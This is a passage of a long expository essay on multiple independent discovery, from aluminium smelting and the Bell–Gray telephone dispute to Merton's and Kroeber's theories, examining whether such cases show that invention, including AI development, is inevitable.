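# Multiple independent discovery and whether invention depends on anyone's decision

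## What a multiple discovery is and the argument built on it

A multiple discovery is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each worked out calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. Since the early twentieth century, sociologists, historians and, more recently, people who build artificial intelligence have used cases like these to argue that technical advance is inevitable and does not depend on anyone's choice. If they are right, a person, firm or state that declines to develop something changes only who develops it. If they are wrong, or right only under certain conditions, declining may also change what gets developed,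 or at least when.

### Hall, Héroult and aluminium

Aluminium is the most plentiful metal in the earth's crust, but it binds so readily to oxygen that it never occurs in nature as a metal, and before 1886 it cost about as much as silver. Its oxide melts at too high a temperature for smelting by heat alone. Physics Today's *Hall-Héroult process* explains that the metal can instead be freed by dissolving the oxide in molten cryolite (a fluoride of sodium and aluminium) and passing an electric current through the mixture. Charles Martin Hall, a recent graduate of Oberlin College in Ohio, did this in the woodshed behind the family house on 23 February 1886. Paul Héroult, who had failed the first year at a French mining school, did the same that spring in a tannery inherited from his father. His French patent is dated 23 April 1886. The process cut the cost of making aluminium about a hundredfold,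 and smelters still use it.

Neither man knew what the other was doing. According to the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum*, Hall applied for an American patent in July and then had to prove that the woodshed experiment came before the date on Héroult's patent. Two postmarked letters to his brother helped settle the matter, as did testimony from his family and from Frank Jewett, the Oberlin chemistry professor who had encouraged the work.

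The electrochemist Beck remarks in *Hall and Héroult and the Discovery of Aluminum Electrolysis* that such a coincidence on two continents appears improbable, but the American Chemical Society lists shared circumstances that make it look less so. Inventors everywhere wanted a cheap way to make aluminium. Electrochemistry had begun to mature as an applied science, manufacturers were developing large dynamos for sale, and chemists had become interested in fluorine compounds. Both men had also read the French chemist Henri Sainte-Claire Deville, who had made aluminium by a more expensive route. According to Beck, Héroult read Deville at fifteen. Hall was struck by Deville's remark that every clay bank was a mine of aluminium, according to a biographical sketch at Today in Science History.

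### Multiples, singletons and replaceability

The sociologist Robert Merton shortened "independent multiple discoveries" to "multiples", a term still in use. A multiple's grade is the number of its independent discoverers. Aluminium smelting has a grade of two and is called a doublet, while a multiple with a grade of three is called a triplet. In *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, the psychologist Simonton (2018) lists four discoverers of the periodic law of the chemical elements: Alexandre-Émile Béguyer de Chancourtois, John Newlands, Julius Lothar Meyer and Dmitri Mendeleev.

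A singleton is a discovery or invention known to have been made only once, though others may have been working towards it. For example, a chemist who is halfway to a result and reads it in a journal will usually drop the work, and the discovery is then recorded as a singleton.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, counted as multiples both discoveries made at about the same time and rediscoveries, in which a scientist unknowingly finds something that someone else found years before. The eighteenth-century chemist Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog essay on Merton, notes that other scientists made the same discoveries after his death. The gap can span centuries. Some historians credit both Pappus, around the year 300, and Paul Guldin, in the early seventeenth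 century, with the theorems that relate the area or volume of a solid of revolution to the path of a centre of mass.

No sharp line separates the two kinds. The philosopher of chemistry Scerri (2015) calls the periodic table an excellent example of simultaneous discovery, while granting that the discovery was spread over part of the 1860s. Stating the time between discoveries is usually more informative: two months for aluminium, some years for the periodic law, and thirteen centuries for the theorems of Pappus.

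The gap matters for judging whether a discoverer was replaceable, meaning that without that person, someone else would have made the discovery within a stated time. The term means very little if no time is stated. Hall was replaceable within two months, because Héroult had the process by 23 April and had learned nothing from Hall. Going by the rediscovery alone, Pappus was replaceable within thirteen hundred years, which would have been too late for anyone who needed the theorems in the year 400.

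A person can also be replaceable for one achievement without being replaceable for everything they did. Beck traces the North American spelling "aluminum" to one of Hall's handbills and his later dominance of production there. Without Hall, Héroult would still have supplied the metal, but North Americans probably would not have adopted that spelling.

### The argument from multiples to inevitability

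Simonton met the argument as a first-year graduate student at Harvard. A sociology professor said that creative genius was no proper subject for a psychologist, because multiples showed creativity to be the output of a social and cultural system. The incandescent lamp is Simonton's illustration of the reasoning. Thomas Edison patented one in the United States in 1879 and Joseph Swan patented another in Britain in the same year, so the lamp would have come even if one of them had never been born, and so by 1879 it had become inevitable whoever was around to get the credit. (Simonton rejects the conclusion, and holds that multiples are no evidence for this kind of determinism.)

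Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Multiples are common.
2. The co-discoverers in a multiple found the same thing.
3. They worked independently of one another.
4. So each of them was replaceable.
5. So invention does not depend on any individual's decision.

People who use the argument seldom set out all five, and often go straight from the existence of multiples to the conclusion. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, summarise Merton as holding that science advances through "multiple, and therefore inevitable, discoveries". They examine a large body of citation data, find that breakthroughs come in multiples, and take this to reinforce the inevitability of scientific progress. Nearly all of the dispute is about whether inevitability follows from the existence of multiples.

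The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 striking cases of multiple discovery in 1922. But as the economist Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, such a list shows only that multiples are possible. To show that they are common, one also has to know how many discoveries nobody duplicated.

It is easy to agree that Hall and Héroult made the same discovery, because both passed a current through the same oxide dissolved in the same molten salt. Li and colleagues use a much looser standard. They count papers as multiple discoveries when they independently displace the same earlier work in later citations, which two papers could do while containing quite different ideas.

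Hall and Héroult worked independently of each other, which is all the argument requires at this point, but both depended on Deville and on the people who built dynamos. This shared inheritance helps explain why they made the discovery at about the same time. It also means that their experiments are not two separate samples of what might have happened. If Deville had never written about aluminium, both men might have spent their twenties on something else.

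If multiples are common, genuine and independent, it follows fairly well that at least the discoverers in the known multiples were replaceable. The step between the last two lines of the argument is a larger leap, from a claim about what happens when one person is missing to a claim about what happens whatever people decide.

### Four conclusions that go under one name

"Inevitable" covers at least four claims in this literature, which differ greatly in strength. The aluminium case supports some of them much more than others.

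The mildest claim is that this particular person was replaceable. For Hall, the evidence is about as good as history ever provides, because his replacement, Héroult, existed and had a dated patent. Héroult had also applied for an American patent in May 1886, so even in the United States someone else was in a position to own the process.

A stronger claim, called conditional inevitability here, is that somebody will almost surely make the discovery once the needed knowledge, tools and number of searchers are in place. Merton held a version of it, and the circumstances of 1886 fit it well. But he also noticed that historians know who solved a problem and usually don't know how many others tried and failed. Two successes might come out of three serious attempts or three hundred, so we can't tell from them how many searchers could have dropped out before the discovery became doubtful.

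Funding bodies of Merton's time wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication". Merton warned that if they funded only one or a few grants per problem, a discovery could become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. So people decide one of the conditions in conditional inevitability, which is how many people are looking.

Another claim is that the timing and order of discoveries were fixed. The economist Heilbroner (1967) gave its classic defence in *Do Machines Make History?*, arguing that the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill and that nuclear power had to follow electricity. Heilbroner's first piece of evidence was simultaneous invention, which suggests that inventors work along a definite frontier of knowledge rather than picking ideas at random. The other two were the absence of sudden leaps and experts' ability to predict roughly what is coming. Heilbroner did not think these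 amounted to a proof. The thesis covered only societies interested in developing a technology of production, and it set no dates, so the order of discoveries might be fixed even if their timing was not.

Aluminium bears out that caution, although its early history does seem to be a sequence in which each step became possible only once the tools for it existed. According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, aluminium was first made by electrolysis in the 1850s, also by two parties independently, once batteries had become strong and reliable enough. A process cheap enough for industry came 32 years later, as large dynamos were reaching the market.

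Héroult had a dynamo, but Hall did not, and ran the woodshed experiments on home-made batteries of zinc, carbon and acid, which used up about a pound of zinc for every ounce of aluminium. If batteries were enough for the discovery, it may have been possible before the mid-1880s. The dynamo may have mattered more as a reason to look for the process than as a tool for finding it, since dynamos would make the process profitable. In that case, the date of the discovery was not fixed by the chemistry, because it also depended on when people thought the search was worthwhile.

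The strongest claim, unconditional inevitability, is that the discovery will come whatever people decide, alone or together. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul's notion of self-augmentation, in which technique grows by its own accumulated effects almost without decisive human intervention, is close to this claim. The argument from multiples does not support a claim this strong.

Take each man singly. If Hall had given up, the process would still have appeared in 1886, thanks to Héroult. If Héroult had given up, it would still have appeared in 1886, thanks to Hall. It does not follow that it would have appeared in 1886 if both had given up. When two ropes hold a weight and either is strong enough alone, cutting one changes nothing, and cutting both drops the weight. Perhaps a third chemist would have had the process by 1890. Given the conditions, that seems likely to me no less than to Merton's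 followers—

though it is a guess from the circumstances, and nobody has a dated patent to back it up.

Both successes also followed people's decisions to pursue them. Hall told a fellow student that he intended to be the one to find the process, and Héroult's mother gave her last 50,000 francs for the dynamo. Turning the discovery into an industry took further decisions. Hall's negotiations with the Cowles company in Cleveland broke down, and production began only after the Pittsburgh metallurgist Alfred Hunt raised $20,000 from friends in 1888.

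The governments of the industrial countries had no reason to ban the electrolysis of aluminium compounds in 1885, but if they had done so and enforced the ban, nobody would have had the process while it held. Hall would still have been just as replaceable, in that his own withdrawal would have made no difference. The dates of the two experiments are not evidence about whether governments could have kept up such a ban.

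Heilbroner gives a real case that points the same way. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, and it took root in neither country, for want of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, mainly through government support and because labour there was expensive and guilds were absent. Its originators were replaceable, and policy still affected where and when anyone used the idea. (It did arrive in the end, so this is evidence for delay and not for prevention.)

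The clearest example of treating the four claims as one is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs. The essay's first example is Hall and Héroult, and it concludes that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". It also accepts that bans can delay a technology, so choices can still affect when it arrives.

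Barnett and colleagues cite different evidence for the claim that nobody can forgo a technology altogether: the spread of nuclear weapons, and failed attempts to control printing, machinery exports and encryption. They accept that human cloning appears to be a counterexample, but think one generation is too short a time to judge by. Their argument is about whether rivals can keep to a shared restriction when breaking it would benefit them, so it has to be judged by the record of such restrictions. Multiples establish only the minimum number of parties a restriction would have to bind, which for aluminium in 1886 was two, on different continents.

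## The lists of multiples from Kroeber to Merton

People were collecting examples of multiples well before anyone counted them. In *English Men of Science* (1874), the statistician Francis Galton noted that John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier had both predicted the planet Neptune, that the electric telegraph had German, English and American inventors, and that simultaneous invention was "notoriously frequent" among patents. Galton concluded that few discoveries are wholly due to one person. He thought that vague ideas circulate in conversation and books until somebody quicker than the rest sees them clearly.

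In Galton's account, a discovery still needed a quicker mind to complete it. Forty-three years later, the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber used much the same facts, including the discovery of Neptune, to argue against Galton's followers.

### Kroeber against the great man

Galton and the statistician Karl Pearson had argued that people inherit mental ability, and had then treated heredity as the main driver of civilisation. In *The Superorganic* (1917), Kroeber accepted the first claim but thought the second did not follow from it. He held that large groups of people have about the same average ability, and that this average cannot change fast. Athens in 450 BC differed enormously in achievement from Athens in 550 BC, but a century is far too short for the Athenians' heredity to have changed to match, so the difference had to come from the knowledge and techniques that people were born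 among. Kroeber argued that a hundred Aristotles living in caves would have done less for science than a dozen plodders in the twentieth century.

Kroeber argued against the great-man view, on which exceptional individuals make history. He accepted that such individuals exist and that ability helps determine who makes a discovery, but he held that the content of the discovery comes from the civilisation. He used multiples as evidence for this because two people with different ancestors and characters had produced the same thing.

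Kroeber's first example was Darwin and Wallace. He argued that if Wallace had died at sea among the Malay islands, and Darwin had fallen mortally ill before publishing, others would have found a mechanism for evolution "immediately, as history reckons time". Wallace had come so close behind Darwin, he reasoned, that others must have been close behind Wallace.

But Wallace's case shows only that one other person reached the idea. Kroeber named no third person who was near it, and "as history reckons time" could cover one year or forty. His account is also a problem for the view that individual decisions make no difference. He says that Darwin had held the idea for twenty years, expecting hostility, and went public only because Wallace had written out the same insight, which means that Darwin's reluctance kept natural selection out of biology for those two decades.

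Kroeber's most dramatic case was Gregor Mendel, who worked out the basic laws of heredity by crossing pea plants and presented them in 1865. Hardly anyone noticed. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak independently discovered the same laws within a few weeks of each other. Kroeber explained both the neglect and the rediscovery by the questions biologists were asking at the time. He thought biologists of the 1860s had probably seen Mendel's paper and found it meaningless, because it answered questions that their field was not yet asking but had taken up by 1900. He added that without the three rediscoverers, six others would have announced the laws within a year. He also insisted that nobody could have discovered Mendelian heredity before 1900.

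But Mendel had already discovered the laws of heredity, using peas and arithmetic. Kroeber's statement is true only if a discovery doesn't count until other scientists take it up. The case is good evidence about how discoveries are taken up, but much more mixed evidence about discovery itself, because Mendel was thirty-five years ahead of the people who rediscovered his laws. Kroeber's six substitutes are a guess that he stated as a certainty.

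Merton later handled the same problem with more care. He argued that the additional discoverers in a multiple are not necessarily superfluous, because a discovery does not become part of science just by being made. Many published findings are overlooked, and a finding that several people announce is more likely to be noticed. On that reading, the second and third rediscoverers of Mendel's laws in 1900 did something useful even though the first already had them.

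Kroeber then listed more than a dozen further cases. Louis Cailletet and Raoul Pictet both liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877, and their results were announced at the same session. Four Americans discovered anaesthesia by ether or nitrous oxide in 1845 and 1846, and spent years fighting over the credit. The list also includes Hall, Héroult and Cowles. Other entries are much looser examples. Kant published the nebular hypothesis, on which the solar system condensed out of a cloud, some forty years before Laplace did. Kroeber also included the South Pole, which Roald Amundsen's and Robert Scott's expeditions reached in the same summer. They were racing each other to a known location, so this was hardly an independent discovery by either.

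Kroeber thought such cases could fill a volume, but gave no rule for what belonged in it and no estimate of how many discoveries had only one discoverer. He conceded that Beethoven, born in Newton's place, would probably not have invented calculus, so ability may come in distinct kinds, but he treated this as a side issue. It is more important than that to whether discoverers are replaceable, because a country can have many gifted people and still have very few who could solve a particular problem.

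### Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases

Five years later, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) came closer to providing data in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 roughly simultaneous multiples. They took the cases from published histories of the sciences and of mechanical invention, so the list left out any multiple that no historian had noticed.

They explained invention by two factors, inborn ability and the stock of existing inventions. They took ability to be in steady supply from one generation to the next, much as Kroeber had, while the stock grows with each new invention. A steady supply of ability can't explain why an invention arrives in one decade and not another, so the timing has to depend on the stock.

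Their example of the electric railway combines a railway with an electric motor. Until both existed, nobody could have built one, however brilliant. Once both existed, any capable engineer who wanted to could combine them, and because there were many capable engineers, several were likely to try at around the same time. If invention depended mainly on very rare minds, such coincidences should also be rare.

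Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions are inevitable if the preconditions are in place, that they do not depend on a single inventor, and that nobody can know them in advance. The last conclusion is hard to reconcile with Heilbroner's later appeal to experts' foresight.

It is hard to say when the preconditions for an invention are in place. Robert Davidson tried out a battery-driven locomotive on the line between Edinburgh and Glasgow in 1842, but it was slow, and batteries were a ruinously expensive way to power a train. Electric railways became practical only after Werner Siemens showed one in Berlin in 1879 that drew its current from a dynamo. The preconditions could therefore be a motor and rails, or they could also include the dynamo. If someone who already knows the outcome can explain any late invention by adding whatever was missing to the list, the thesis can't be proved wrong.

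To make it a real claim, one would have to first list an invention's preconditions and then see how long the invention took. That is hard if inventions can't be known in advance.

A steady supply of ability also doesn't guarantee a steady supply of inventors. Even if each generation is born equally clever, schooling, wages and patrons affect how many clever people work on motors. Ogburn and Thomas's first factor is therefore less constant than it looks, and policy causes some of the variation.

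### Merton and Barber's 264 cases

Four decades later Merton complained that nobody had done much with any of this. People kept noticing multiples, drawing the same moral and stopping there. Merton traced the main ingredients of the idea back some 350 years to Francis Bacon, and named a long series of later people who had stated it, among them the historian Macaulay, Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein and the leader writers of the London *Times*. The theory of multiples was itself a multiple, an "hypothesis confirmed by its own history". (Merton had a further suggestion, that studying multiples might make scientists less bitter about being beaten, and then found that the mathematician R. L. Wilder had already made it.)

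It's a nice point, but weak confirmation. The people on Merton's list count as independent discoverers only if they didn't get the idea from one another, but several were among the most widely read authors of their day. Merton also conceded that scientists have sometimes arrived independently at the same error, so the fact that many people reached an idea may just mean that it was easy to reach.

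Merton's own contribution was to study cases systematically. With Elinor Barber, Merton picked 264 multiples for close examination. By grade they break down as follows:

| Grade | Multiples |
|---|---|
| 2 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 |

Later researchers fitted statistical models to these counts, but no model is needed to see that about two-thirds of the 264 cases are doublets and only 34 had four or more discoverers. In the typical case, then, there is one known substitute, as there was for Hall, and no direct evidence of what would have happened without both discoverers.

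Merton and Barber also recorded how often the discoverers fought over who was first. Of the 36 multiples from before 1700, 92% led to strenuous disputes. The share was 72% in the eighteenth century, 74% in the first half of the nineteenth, 59% in the second half, and 33% in the first half of the twentieth. Merton tentatively suggested that as more people worked in each field, scientists came to expect others to make the same discoveries. That may be right, but old multiples may also be remembered because of the quarrels over them, in which case the peaceful ones from the seventeenth century have been forgotten.

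### Singletons as interrupted multiples

A possible objection to all these lists is that they leave out the discoveries nobody duplicated. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, answered by proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples," including the ones that look like singletons. On this view, multiples are the normal case and singletons need explaining.

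The explanation is interruption, as when a chemist drops a half-finished project after reading the result in a journal. If this happens often, the number of recorded multiples depends partly on how fast news travels. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, recalls that one stated goal of the Science Citation Index, a tool for tracing which papers cite which, was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication. To the extent that such a tool works, it turns would-be multiples into singletons without changing how many people were pursuing the same discovery.

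Some evidence that a singleton usually had rivals close behind comes from discoveries that rivals had no chance to read about. Merton's example is Cavendish's unpublished results, which others rediscovered. Other evidence comes from scientists who learned that someone had beaten them. In the 1950s, an American information service for biologists advertised that it would spare them the distress of finding, just as they were about to send off a manuscript, that someone else had already done the work. The advertisement implies that this sometimes happened.

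Merton also argued from the way scientists behave, and the historian of science Brooke counts this among the more plausible arguments for the reversal. Scientists keep quiet about early results and rush out papers to claim priority. When prominent American scientists were asked what motivated them, rivalry was the most common answer after curiosity. Biographers tend to deny that their subjects were like this. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biographer says a scientist cared nothing for priority, a priority dispute will probably turn up not many pages later. Merton and Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud was interested in priority, although his biographer Ernest Jones wrote that he never was.

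People hide their notes only if they think somebody else might be close to the same discovery, and working scientists are in a fairly good position to know. But their secrecy falls well short of showing that nearly every project has a rival. Merton himself explains the behaviour by saying that science rewards originality and gives little to whoever comes second. Scientists would therefore have reason to be anxious and hurry even if only one project in five had a serious rival and most singletons were exactly what they seem.

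### What would count against the reversal

Almost nothing would refute Merton's claim, as he worded it, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle" multiples. "In principle" allows for a second discoverer who never turned up, and he set no date by which the second discovery has to happen. If a result has gone unrepeated for fifty years, one can always say that its publication discouraged everyone else from pursuing it, or that the rediscovery is still to come.

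Adding a time limit makes the thesis testable. The best test uses discoveries that were written down but left unpublished, or made and then lost, because news of them could not have interrupted rivals' work. If rivals are usually close to the same discovery, someone else should have made most of these again before long. A historian could choose a set of such papers without knowing what happened next, and count how many of the results other people reached within, say, twenty years. If most of the results stayed unknown until the papers were found, the thesis would be wrong for that period and field.

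The famous cases differ in whether, and how soon, a lost discovery was made again. Others did rediscover Cavendish's results. Mendel's paper was published but largely ignored, and his findings were rediscovered between twenty and forty years later. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator, which divers found in a shipwreck off the island of Antikythera, and nothing of comparable complexity is known from the next thousand years. These cases are famous partly because the rediscovery eventually came and somebody noticed it. An idea that only one person ever had, and that then vanished, would leave no record, so the well-known examples make rediscovery look more dependable than it is.

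Historians could also look for people who were working toward the same discovery when someone else published it. If publication made them stop, there should be laboratory notebooks, grant applications or half-written manuscripts from their work. Finding such records for most of a random sample of singletons would strongly support Merton. Failing to find them would be weaker evidence against him, because people seldom write up projects they abandon.

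Luck could also explain some singletons. If several people each have a modest chance of solving a problem, sometimes exactly one will succeed without anyone having been interrupted. So even a complete list of singletons would not show how many were multiples cut short.

### Genius as many scientists in one

Merton thought great scientists made a difference even if someone else would eventually have made each of their discoveries. In his theory, it would have taken many different people to make all the discoveries that one great scientist made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his description of a scientific genius as "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists".

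Merton's example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who kept discovering things that others had discovered too, including an estimate of the size of atoms. Josef Loschmidt in Vienna and George Johnstone Stoney had already shown how to calculate a limit on the number of atoms in a given space from the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a swarm of moving particles. Kelvin later made a similar estimate on the same basis and sent it to *Nature*. Today in Science History quotes him as saying he was "quite unaware" of their work. He added that questions of priority matter little compared with insight into nature. Loschmidt and Stoney could replace Kelvin on the size of atoms, but other people matched his work on other problems, so it would take all of them together to replace him entirely.

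Merton went further than Kroeber, who set out only to show that someone else would have made any given discovery. On Merton's account, a scientist can be replaceable in each discovery and still matter a good deal to the pace of science. Without Kelvin, each of his results would have had to wait for its own discoverer. Some of these people, such as Loschmidt, were already at work, but others might have been decades away. Anyone who took over one of Kelvin's problems would also have had to put aside other work.

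The evidence for the theory is limited. Merton pointed to the large number of multiples in which undoubted geniuses took part. But a scientist who publishes hundreds of papers will overlap with others more often than one who publishes five, even if genius has nothing to do with it. It would be more useful to know what share of a great scientist's discoveries other people also made, and how long they took. If Kelvin's contemporaries duplicated nearly all of his work within a few years, he was a fast worker whom a large enough group could match. If they duplicated a third of it, any irreplaceable contribution might be in the other two-thirds, which a list of multiples leaves out.

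## When two discoveries count as the same and as independent

Every entry on the lists of Kroeber, Ogburn and Thomas, and Merton rests on two judgements: that the people named found the same thing, and that none of them got it from another. Ogburn and Thomas took labels such as "telegraph" and "steamboat" from the histories they used. Such a label can cover machines with little in common, and it doesn't show who had read whose work.

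### One name, several inventions

In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler argued that many of the listed multiples are different inventions that share a name, so the lists overstate how often two people invent the same thing. The historian Edward Constant examined the differences between inventions that share a name in a 1978 study of the steam turbine and the Pelton water wheel. These differences matter a great deal for the turbine and rather less for the water wheel.

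A steam turbine turns a shaft by driving steam against blades. Steam expanding from a boiler can leave a nozzle at a kilometre a second, and a single wheel uses it efficiently only if the blades move about half as fast. In the 1880s Gustaf de Laval in Sweden accepted the high speed and built small wheels that spun about 30,000 times a minute. In 1884 Charles Parsons in England instead let the pressure fall a little at a time across many rows of blades, so that the steam never moved very fast. Charles Curtis in the United States and Auguste Rateau in France divided up the work in other ways in the 1890s.

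De Laval, Parsons, Curtis and Rateau each invented a steam turbine. But de Laval's design suited small machines, while engineers could scale up Parsons's to run power stations and battleships. If Parsons had given up engineering in 1883, de Laval's turbine would not have met those larger needs. Curtis's or Rateau's might have, some ten or fifteen years later. A list that simply credits the steam turbine to four inventors therefore makes Parsons look much easier to replace than he was.

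A jet of water turns a Pelton wheel by striking cups around its rim. In the 1870s several mechanics in the Californian goldfields were making similar wheels. The wheel Lester Pelton patented in 1880 had a ridge down the middle of each cup, which split the jet and let the water escape on both sides with little energy left. At a mining company's trial in 1883, Pelton's wheel turned about 90% of the water's energy into work, and its nearest rival about 77%. Strictly speaking, these were different inventions, but a mine that couldn't get Pelton's wheel could have bought the next best one and lost about a seventh of its power.

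### Energy, oxygen and Keynes

It is harder to tell whether two people had the same scientific idea than whether they built the same machine, because an idea can't be put on a test bench. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, faced this problem in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959). He named twelve pioneers who each reached some part of the principle that energy changes form but is never created or destroyed. Robert Mayer, a ship's doctor, started from the colour of sailors' blood in the tropics. James Joule measured how much a falling weight warmed water by stirring it. Hermann von Helmholtz reasoned from the laws of mechanics.

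Kuhn pointed out that these people did not say the same thing. In his account, a jumble of experiments and concepts appeared in the 1840s, and physicists later assembled them into the theory. He still called it a simultaneous discovery, and asked why so many of the pieces appeared around the same time. The historians Bowler and Morus (2020) add that people began using the word "energy" for the conserved quantity rather late, and that some of the principle's supposed discoverers doubted whether energy really existed in nature.

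In *The discovery of the conservation of energy*, the historian Elkana rejected Kuhn's label. He held that the pioneers were working on different problems and gave different answers, which look the same only to someone who already knows the finished theory. If Elkana is right, the case shows that many people were working near the subject in the 1840s, but not that any of them could have replaced another. Without Joule, Mayer would not have measured how much heat a falling weight produces by stirring water, and without Helmholtz, it is not obvious which of the others would have written out the general mathematical statement.

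The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test, under which a discovery counts only if it was its author's central message. He applied it to John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936, whose central message, as Patinkin understood it, was that changes in output bring saving and investment into balance, so an economy can settle at high unemployment. Other economists, including Michał Kalecki in Poland and a group in Stockholm, had published similar ideas earlier. Patinkin found that they had mostly been working on other problems, and that where the problem was similar, their treatment of it was not part of their central messages, so by this test Keynes had no co-discoverer.

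Patinkin's test is reasonable because a writer who makes a remark in passing and does nothing with it would probably not have done the famous author's work if that author had been missing. But the test can exclude people who matter. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* describes German economists who anticipated and applied Keynesian theories before the *General Theory* came out, then rejected parts of Keynes's version. Their central message was different from his, but a government that wanted a way out of a slump might have done well enough with it. The test therefore works for asking who else would have changed economic theory, but much less well for asking who else would have supplied the policies.

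Who discovered oxygen depends on what counts as discovering it. The sociologists Lynch and Coulter recount in *Discovery and discovering work in the sciences* that Kuhn thought at least three people had a legitimate claim. If discovering oxygen means having some in a vessel, everyone who ever bottled air discovered it. If it means collecting the gas and noticing that it is unusual, Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley both qualify, though Priestley took it for ordinary air with something removed. Antoine Lavoisier named it oxygen in 1777, but believed for the rest of his life that it was the principle of acidity. If discovering oxygen means understanding it as chemists do now, none of the three discovered it.

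Lynch and Coulter also discuss the sociologist Augustine Brannigan's observation that scientists treat a finding as a discovery only if, among other things, it is unprecedented. A team that announces a result without knowing that another team has already announced it is therefore recorded as having confirmed it. This convention lowers the count of multiples, while historians' broad labels raise it, and nobody knows which error is larger.

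### How coarse a description to use

Schmookler's objection can be put a little more exactly. Every lamp with a thin carbon filament is an electric lamp, but many electric lamps have no carbon filament. So at least as many people invented "an electric lamp" as invented "an electric lamp with a thin carbon filament". The same goes for probabilities. If *A* is a detailed description of an invention and *B* is a looser one that covers it, then the chance that somebody would have produced a *B* is at least as high as the chance that somebody would have produced an *A*:

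P(*B*) ≥ P(*A*)

The more broadly we describe discoveries, the more multiples we find, and the less we can infer from each one about what was bound to happen. In 1870, it was very likely that someone would soon make a better electric light, but that doesn't settle what kind it would be, what year it would appear, or whether anybody could afford it.

Descriptions can also be loose about time. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Lemley (2011) calls the steamboat "a classic example of independent invention" and cites a history with eight inventors. He also says that Robert Fulton patented his decades after other claimants, so the later builders had plenty of time to learn from the earlier ones.

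Describing inventions in as much detail as possible also fails, because every invention then becomes unique and no evidence could show that an inventor was replaceable. Even Hall's and Héroult's aluminium cells differed in their vessels and their sources of current. It is more sensible to describe an invention by the features that mattered to its intended users, and to settle on those features before looking at who else came close. Aluminium easily meets this standard for a multiple discovery, since buyers wanted cheap metal and both processes produced it. The turbine does not meet it for anyone who wanted to run a power station in 1890.

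### The telephone on 14 February 1876

The telephone is probably the most famous multiple invention, because Bell's and Gray's papers reached the Patent Office on the same day. Bell filed a patent application, while Gray filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor was still working on something. If someone else applied to patent the same thing, the office would tell the inventor who had filed the caveat, and the two could contest who was first.

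The documents shared one important idea, a current that would rise and fall continuously with the sound. Bell's patent claimed the sending of sounds "by causing electrical undulations, similar in form to the vibrations of the air". A voice makes the air vibrate in a complicated pattern, and a listener needs that pattern, as well as the pitch, to recognise a word. In 1860 Philipp Reis in Germany had built a transmitter that opened and closed a circuit with each vibration, which sent the pitch but lost most of the pattern.

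They differed in how to produce that current, and in how much they had built:

| | Bell | Gray |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Patent application | Caveat |
| Main transmitter described | A membrane moves a piece of iron near an electromagnet, which induces a varying current | A membrane moves a wire up and down in a liquid, which varies the circuit's resistance |
| Variable resistance | In a short passage, with mercury "or other liquid" as the example | The basis of the design |
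| Built by that day | An instrument that carried voice-like sounds but no clear words | Receivers for musical tones, but not the transmitter |

So nobody had a telephone that could carry a sentence on the day Bell and Gray filed. Bell got one to work on 10 March, three days after the Patent Office issued his patent. For that test he used a wire dipped in acidified water, an arrangement similar to Gray's.

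People have argued about that resemblance ever since. A copy of the application that Bell gave an associate to file in Britain lacks the passage on variable resistance, and critics infer that Bell or his lawyers added it after learning what was in Gray's caveat. In 1886 the patent examiner, Zenas Wilber, swore that he had shown Bell the caveat and taken money from him. But Wilber had earlier sworn the opposite, and Bell denied the story under oath. Bell did admit that he learned from Wilber which passage of his application conflicted with Gray's caveat. Bell's defenders reply that the mercury example is not in the caveat, and that the electromagnetic telephone Bell went on to sell owed nothing to Gray. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, cite four works that contest the telephone's standing as an independent invention.

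The shared filing date of Bell and Gray, 14 February, is less remarkable than it looks. Bell had been holding his application back so that his associate could file in Britain first, but his future father-in-law, Gardiner Hubbard, had the lawyers file it without waiting. Some critics suspect that Hubbard had heard about Gray's caveat, in which case the dates coincided because one side was watching the other. Otherwise, 14 February is only the day both sides' lawyers filed, some time after each inventor had reached the idea.

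The courts did not clear up the history either. When the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent in 1888, three of the seven justices dissented. Lemley notes that they believed Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, had preceded both Bell and Gray, and that they called his claim "overwhelming".

If Bell had dropped out in 1875, Gray would still have had the idea on paper within a few months, but he might not have built a telephone. He wrote in 1876 that the talking telegraph was scientifically interesting but had no commercial value at present, and he put his effort into sending several telegraph messages along one wire. Edison was also experimenting with currents of varying strength. One of them would probably have produced a working telephone within a few years, though this is an estimate based on what they were doing at the time. The coincidence of dates adds little support to that estimate,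 and none if the critics are right about the caveat.

### Copying, news and a shared literature

Two discoverers usually count as independent if neither took the discovery from the other. But one can still depend on the other, or both on someone else, in at least three ways, and each affects the argument from multiples differently.

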